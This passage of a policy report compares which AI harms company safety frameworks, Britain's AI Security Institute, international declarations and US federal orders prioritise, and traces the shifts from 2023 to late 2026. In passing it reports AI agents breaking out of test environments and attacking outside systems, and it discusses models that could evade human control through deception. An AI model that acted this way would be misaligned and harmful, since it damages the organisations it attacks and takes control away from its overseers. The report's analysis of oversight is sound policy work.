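| Company | Main risks | Fraud, extremism or child abuse? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | No |
| Anthropic (2026) | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, misaligned models in high-stakes settings | No |
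| Google DeepMind (2025) | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | No |
| Meta (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No |
| xAI (2025) | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control | No |
| Microsoft (2025) | CBRN, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | No |
| Amazon (2025) | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | No |
| NVIDIA (2025) | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | No |
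| Cohere (2025) | Cybercrime, child sexual exploitation, harmful output in ordinary use | Child abuse |

None of the nine lists includes fraud or extremism as a risk in its own right, and only Cohere's includes child abuse. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, leaves out some risks that its larger rivals put first, namely nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models. It considers the research on them too immature.

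Companies address fraud, extremism and child abuse mostly through their usage policies, not the rules that can delay a release. OpenAI's framework, for example, would not require the company to delay a new model even if it were far better than the last one at writing scam messages or recruiting for an armed group. The one exception, as in the California and New York laws, is theft or extortion that a model commits on its own.

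### What outside assessors found

Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI assessed how much the frameworks commit companies to. They based 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One or two researchers scored the companies first, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

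Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20%, Microsoft and Amazon at 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA at 16% each, and Cohere at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low, but the benchmark was deliberately ambitious, and industries such as aviation have had decades to develop their practices. Even so, a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

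The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a vague promise earns less than a firm one. A company with good safety practices that it doesn't publish would do badly if its document were short, while one that set its danger thresholds much too high could still do well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The scoring probably also favours the usual list of harms, because the criterion for covering known risks is built around CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, so a company that added fraud would gain little.

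For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence up to June 2026 on nine companies and asked seven outside experts to grade the companies. On safety frameworks, one of six subjects, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Such grades depend heavily on who sits on the panel, and the experts could weigh the evidence as they liked. Still, both assessments put the same two companies at the top and found the same main weakness, that outsiders cannot easily check the commitments.

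They differ slightly, ranking Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta for publishing concrete threat scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, and marked Google DeepMind down for often using "may".

### Commitments that became weaker

Companies have used the word "may" more often as they have revised their frameworks. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify the authorities. The final version also omitted specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

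Google DeepMind made some of its thresholds less precise. One version gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the next referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. The company also began allowing itself to justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models, which is the kind of moving baseline that Ziosi and colleagues warn against.

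Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development on its own if it could not make a model safe. It published its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes elsewhere. The usual defence of such a change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. That is a serious argument, but a promise that depends on what rivals do gives the public little protection when competition is fiercest. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

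A rewritten document does not necessarily mean that a company has become less careful in practice, and OpenAI did pause some training in 2026. Anthropic strengthened oversight in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### Risks that nobody has listed

Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% for committing to look for kinds of risk they had not already identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. In 2023 OpenAI described its list of risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a team effort to find new ones, but by 2025 its framework no longer included that promise. Meta comes closest to a working process for finding new risks after release. It holds workshops and threat-modelling exercises that can add a new area of risk to its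 framework, though it has not said how often it holds them.

Some alleged harms fall outside the capabilities that companies track. According to the Future of Life Institute, families have sued OpenAI and Google over claims that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later died by suicide. Neither company tracks self-harm as a dangerous capability. OpenAI was studying how its models affect users' emotional well-being when it rewrote its framework in 2025, but it put that research outside the framework, along with persuasion.

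## The United Kingdom and the international summits: from AI safety to AI security

In February 2025 the British government changed its AI priorities without passing a law. It renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and removed bias from the institute's list of concerns.

### The remit before and after

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit. According to the technology news site eWeek, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. The goal did not rank these risks, so the staff had to choose which to work on. By early 2025 their work covered crime and security, the effects of AI on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and how well safeguards work, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’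 as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave four examples of the serious risks AISI would concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and look for ways to stop abusers making sexual images of children with AI. AISI would also work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

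The four examples also left out loss of control, the most extreme risk covered by the 2023 goal. Kyle raised it ten days later, when he told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

Kyle could make the change by ministerial decision because AISI is part of a government department. He had earlier told technology executives that a planned AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, according to eWeek. Such a law might have fixed the institute's remit and made it harder for the next minister to change.

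### Did the work change?

Ministers denied that much had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, his statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI safely). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

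The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, disagreed. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director there, told The Independent that the narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", including some the government had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change another downgrade of ethics in AI development.

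Kyle's word "always" is hard to reconcile with a launch goal that named bias and misinformation. But AISI's later work supports him on several other points. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million fund offering researchers up to £200,000 per project. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists misuse, failures in critical systems such as energy grids, and human oversight of autonomous AI among the fund's subjects. Research on control therefore continued, although the February list had omitted it. AISI also did not abandon every social question, since its researchers worked on Hackenburg and colleagues' June 2026 study of AI persuasion.

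The critics were right about bias. The two programmes Kyle named may do useful work, but he did not say that either would test frontier models before release, which is AISI's particular strength. If a new model marked down job applicants from one ethnic group, British officials might not find out until employers had started using it.

There is a reasonable case for moving the work on bias out of AISI, provided that somebody elsewhere has the means to do it. Outsiders can test a released chatbot for bias with little more than a set of matched job applications, whereas testing it for help with biological weapons takes rare expertise and links to the security services. An institute with limited staff (AISI had "over a hundred" technical experts in October 2026) should probably do the work that nobody else can. Kyle's two statements gave no budget for the fairness work, however. They also gave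 none for the criminal misuse team, which covers fraud and child sexual abuse, the two crimes on the new list.

### Where the money went in October 2026

By autumn 2026 ministers had a clearer order of priorities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Ahmed (2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*) that he was "much more focused" on the rise in cybersecurity risk. He then mentioned biochemical risk, followed by models that exceed their instructions. He thought it took some severe leaps of logic to turn the last of these into a threat to human existence.

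The measures of 12 October 2026 were mostly about cyberattacks and AI agents. Ministers decided to extend two pilot projects that had used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre began planning how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Ministers also said they would look at ways to identify and report near misses.

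Funding followed on 24 October. The package included £415 million for security, about two-thirds of the roughly £600 million total that CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reported. The table compares the security spending in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) with the harms that the government listed in 2025.

| Harm listed in 2025 | New money in October 2026 | What it pays for |
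|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | £165 million, all for biology | £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab; £65 million for monitoring and for medicines against priority pathogens |
| Cyberattacks | £130 million | £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in critical infrastructure; £60 million for cyber defence using AI agents |
| Fraud | No separate sum | |
| Child sexual abuse | No separate sum | |
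| Several harms at once | £120 million | AISI's testing, research and technical standards |

Biology received the largest share, even though Narayan had put cyber risk first a month earlier. The new lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will not test whether chatbots help terrorists. Its work would help against a natural epidemic as much as against an attack, which makes the money easier to justify when nobody knows how likely an AI-assisted attack is.

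OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million in computing, model credits and support, twice the government's contribution. The state will therefore depend on two companies for its biological defences while another of its institutes judges whether their models are dangerous. The lab will be an independent non-profit, which separates the two roles, at least formally.

AISI's £120 million is a large sum for a body of its kind. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American counterpart's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. That implies a budget of about £60 million a year for AISI, so the new money equals around two years' spending. Some of it may go to the criminal misuse team, but the Treasury's description mentions only testing, research and standards.

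The missing sums for fraud and child sexual abuse may not mean that ministers care less about them. The government has a separate strategy for fraud, and a criminal ban costs the Treasury little, so spending figures understate the priority given to it. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that responsibility "begins with protecting people from new social harms", and his first example was the ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Britain now deals with fraud and child sexual abuse mainly through criminal and online safety law, and with weapons and cyberattacks mainly through spending on science and defence. The 2025 remit had put all four under one institute.

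### A package without duties on developers

None of these measures requires an AI company to do anything before it releases a model. Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but this was a request. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough, since the minister thought a major attack on Britain like the breach of Australia's health system by OpenAI's agents was "likely, if not inevitable".

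The nearest thing to a binding rule was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament. It would cover essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers were considering whether to strengthen it against loss of control. Even if they did, most of the obligations would probably fall on the hospital or power company under attack, and few on the developer of the AI model behind the attack.

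Britain has some reason to hesitate. The leading American and Chinese developers are outside its jurisdiction, and AISI's access to their unreleased models depends on goodwill that it might lose if Britain passed a new law. Narayan also argued that openly distributed models make it impossible for any country to protect itself alone. Yet the EU imposes duties on foreign companies that sell models in its market, and California's law covers risks that extend well beyond the state.

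Companies' goodwill also has limits. When MPs questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November, the Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that people in the laboratories were themselves asking for intervention. He offered principles for an international agreement but did not promise a duty in British law. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

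### The harms named at the summits

International declarations have narrowed in a similar way, though they departed from this trend for a long period in between. The table lists the harms that each declaration singles out and who supported it.

| Declaration | Harms singled out | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Cyberattacks, misuse of biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control | 28 countries, including the United States and China |
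| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Mainly about access and sustainability; mentions risks to reliable information | About 60 signatories, including China, without the United States or the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Secure and trustworthy AI in general | 86 countries and two international organisations |
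| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, growing autonomy, misalignment, loss of control | Six countries and ten companies at its launch, without the United States, China, Google or Meta |

The Seoul summit added chemical weapons to the list, and the Paris Call widened that entry to all CBRN threats. The Paris Call also added misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It omits disinformation, which was on the Bletchley list, and bias, which had a smaller place at Bletchley in a general passage on fairness and human rights. Cyberattacks and loss of control are on both the Bletchley and Paris Call lists.

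Fraud, extremist content and sexual abuse images were not among the main concerns at Bletchley or Seoul, nor are they in the Paris Call. AISI's 2025 remit therefore covered crime more broadly than the declarations did, but social harm more narrowly than the Bletchley declaration. Diplomats may regard such crimes as work for national police forces. That makes some sense for abuse images, which most countries can prosecute under their own laws, but less for online fraud, where criminals and victims are often in different countries.

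The Paris summit of February 2025 interrupted this sequence. Its French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the final statement was mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. Britain refused to sign it in the same week that it renamed its institute. The government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security. The United States also refused, and its vice-president, J.D. Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his speech. Some observers suspected that Britain was following the United States, which the British government denied. Britain's stated reason is at least consistent with what Kyle announced in Munich a few days later.

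Since 2024, the declarations with the widest support have been the vaguest about harm. Eighty-six countries endorsed New Delhi's general text, while six initially backed the much more specific Paris Call.

### Who signed the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Developers who signed it agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a phrase that leaves them considerable discretion. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to share warnings of serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents.

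The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list probably includes countries that attended but did not sign. *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, also counts six signatories. It reports that the leaders of eight other countries joined France at the meeting, and these nine countries are the same nine on the Dutch list. The declaration remained open, so the other three could have signed later, but on this evidence Britain did not sign at the launch. That is odd, because the harms in the declaration are close to those that AISI studies.

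The missing signatories matter more. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. It sets no common limit on risk, so each company still decides how much risk to accept. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it.

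### Control moves to the top

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. On 30 November Burnham proposed that members of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, sign a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit. Britain will chair the G20 that year.

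The compact would rest on four principles, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

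The proposal puts control first and does not list particular kinds of misuse. It also uses the word "safety", which ministers had removed from the institute's name 21 months earlier.

The proposal followed from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Control had been missing from the minister's list in 2025, but AISI's scientists had kept studying it and were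 able to raise it again with a prime minister.

Burnham's more immediate worry was cyberattacks. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection may account for part of that rise. Days before he spoke, an attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline, and Burnham said that AI tools had helped the attackers.

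The compact will need the support of the United States, which chairs the G20 until Britain takes over. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and the White House reportedly warned other members against new global rules. China, also a member, signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement or the Paris Call. Because the G20 works by consensus, either government could block the compact or insist on wording as general as New Delhi's. AISI plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

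## The United States: from a broad executive order to national security risks

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, so presidents set federal priorities mainly through executive orders and agreements with companies. An executive order directs federal agencies. It can impose new duties on companies only if an existing law allows that, and the next president can revoke it immediately.

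### The harms of 2023

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 covered most of the harms that people were worried about at the time. He warned in its opening that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and threaten national security. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight guiding principles without ranking them. The first, on safety and security, highlights biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Others cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. In the civil rights principle, Biden said AI had already deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare.

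One definition in the order was much narrower. A "dual-use foundation model" was a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, and Biden gave three examples of how:

- it makes CBRN weapons substantially easier for non-experts to create or obtain;
- it enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically;
- it evades human control through deception or concealment.

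A model met Biden's definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The definition's examples did not include fraud, discrimination or privacy. Much of the short list that federal officials use under Trump in 2026 was already in that definition.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). In a second order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan.

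### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

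The department told CAISI to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also wanted CAISI to compare American and foreign AI, search adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways in) and foreign influence, and help industry write voluntary standards. Abroad, CAISI would represent the United States in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

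The list no longer included nuclear and radiological weapons or evasion of human control. The department mentioned covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems only as something to look for in adversaries' products. The word "demonstrable" favours harms that testers can already show in a laboratory, as OpenAI's measurability criterion does. Loss of control was hard to demonstrate in June 2025, thirteen months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

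In an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition (Carvao (2025)). Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to establish CAISI in law, thought the old and new bodies had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Both views have some merit. CAISI kept testing frontier models, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, remained its head of AI safety. But as well as looking for dangers in American models, CAISI now has to argue against foreign rules on them, and those two jobs can conflict.

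### The 2025 Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave "bias" a different meaning. Under Biden it had meant treating people unequally, but Trump's officials worried about "top-down ideological bias", a political slant that developers build into a model. The plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) recommends that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them objective and free of such bias. It also calls for CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

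Officials also wanted to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from a voluntary guide to managing AI risks published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the guide does not mention misinformation.

Another recommendation, which could matter more to victims of ordinary AI harms, called for officials to review every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had opened under Biden and make sure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan still addressed workers, mainly through training, retraining and studies of how AI affects jobs.

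The plan was firmer on biosecurity. It warned that AI could help malicious people synthesise dangerous pathogens, and its main remedy targeted purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA rather than chatbots. Every institution with federal research funding would have to buy these from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this rather than accept an institution's word. Suppliers would also share data on suspicious customers.

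This remedy works whichever model an attacker uses, including models with published weights, which the same plan encouraged.

The AI Action Plan also put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for cyber risks and for CBRN and explosive weapons risks. This restored nuclear and radiological threats, which Lutnick's statement had omitted seven weeks earlier. The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It recommended a research programme on AI control through the Pentagon's advanced research agency, largely because unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence.

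### June 2026: early access to new models

Trump's next major order, on 2 June 2026, was almost entirely about cyberattacks, because the newest models had become much better at finding software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

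Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed. If it qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump also ordered a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding software flaws and releasing fixes.

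Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold, so the order would not cover a model that is dangerous in biology but poor at hacking. The order does not mention CAISI, but the scheme's designers must consult several officials, including NIST's director.

Fraud has a small place in the order. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking, under laws that include those on identity fraud and wire fraud. That priority would cover a criminal who used AI to break into a bank's computers and steal from its customers, but not one who used a cloned voice to persuade a pensioner to send money, because that involves no hacking.

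Trump also ruled out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nevertheless argued that the classified test was a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order had provided, because the test could measure when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

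According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first major case of the United States using export control law directly against AI models rather than chips. In a letter, Lutnick set out Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing future models, and report malicious activity.

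OpenAI accepted limits on the release of GPT-5.6 without a formal order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that, at the government's request, the company first offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

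The episode is hard to place in a ranking of harms because the department cited national security without giving a detailed public reason for the controls (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Officials may have feared that foreign intelligence agencies would use the models for hacking, which would fit the June order.

Critics also suspected that the decision was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. In January the Pentagon had cancelled a $200 million deal because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether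 the decision was based on security or politics.

### The White House Accord

In September Trump turned to the companies, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The name comes from another order Trump issued that day, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

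Companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino reported:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

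The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the same areas the Commerce Department assigned to CAISI in 2025. It also adds that models must not hack or enter technical systems in ways nobody intended. This returned loss of control to the federal list, mainly in the form of such intrusions, which had just embarrassed three of the signatories.

The accord was a change for an administration that had distrusted outside evaluators. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials disliked many evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

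The accord is also weak. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, were not among the six signatories.

On 3 December the White House met the companies and announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed:

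- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting the controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company has minimum internal standards for its controls, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments. But the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before the minimum standards have to exist. Those standards are internal, so an auditor could confirm that a company met a low standard it had set for itself.

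### What the federal list kept, dropped and added

The table compares Biden's order with the two main federal documents of 2026, the June order and the accord.

| Harm | October 2023 | June and September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Among the most pressing security risks | Main subject of the order; also in the accord | Kept, now first |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Example of a dangerous model's abilities | Accord only | Kept |
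| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Example of a dangerous model's abilities | Absent | Dropped |
| Loss of control | Models that evade human control | Monitoring of alignment; models that hack in unintended ways | Kept, mainly as hacking |
| Fraud | Named in the opening and under consumer protection | Only where the criminal also hacks a computer | Mostly dropped |
| Discrimination | Guiding principle | Absent | Dropped |
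| Disinformation | Named in the opening | Absent | Dropped |
| Harm to workers | Guiding principle | Absent | Dropped |
| Loss of privacy | Guiding principle | Only as data theft by hackers | Mostly dropped |
| Theft of American technology by adversaries | Not among the eight principles | Stated aim of the order | Added |

"Dropped" means only that a harm is missing from these two documents. Fraud and many forms of discrimination are still illegal, and in 2025 Trump signed a federal law against sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. Nuclear threats are still in the Action Plan.

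### The administration's reasons and its critics'

Trump's main reason for keeping the list short is competition. In the June order he credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and he has said of the race with China that "whoever wins AI wins". Officials also see some of the dropped subjects as excuses for censorship or, in the Action Plan's words, "social engineering agendas". The accord's premise is that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely.

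Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He told the Associated Press this after Trump appointed a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the director of the government's personnel office and the chairman of the FTC, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Of the four, only the FTC chairman comes from an agency with consumer protection as a main task. The group's report on AI's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days, or by early February 2027, may show whether Toh is right.

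The case for AISI's narrower remit also applies to the federal list, since courts, state regulators and existing laws can deal with a biased recruitment tool. But the administration has also tried to weaken the states' role. In December 2025 Trump signed an order on overriding state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) links that order to the June one. The White House's proposal for a federal AI law would also override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The federal government can reasonably leave discrimination to the states, but if it also stops them from regulating AI, some harms may have no regulator with the power to act on them.

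### Voluntary rules, enforced rules and secrets

Almost everything the government asks of developers is formally voluntary, including early access, CAISI's testing agreements and the accord. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the June order could not have created a mandatory licensing scheme, because the order invoked no existing statute and courts would quickly have blocked one.

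The export controls, which rest on a separate law, were the clearest case of enforcement against a developer. They changed what "voluntary" means, because a company that declines to give the government early access now knows that officials can restrict its model after release. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the system as "de facto involuntary licensing", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) agreed that the framework was voluntary "in name only".

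They may overstate the case a little. A real licensing system would have criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, and would apply to every developer. In June 2026 two companies, one under an order and the other at the government's request, accepted limits on three models. That is enough to make other developers cautious, but not enough for them to know which abilities will get a model blocked.

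They cannot look it up, either. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In September a group of organisations asked for its release in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed the text while drafting its own rules. The cyber test is classified. In May the Commerce Department removed the page describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation, and in June CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models.

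Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a cyber test would help developers train for it and could show attackers which skills matter most. These reasons hardly apply to the rules on who gives access to what, and when.

### Can CAISI do what it has been told to do?

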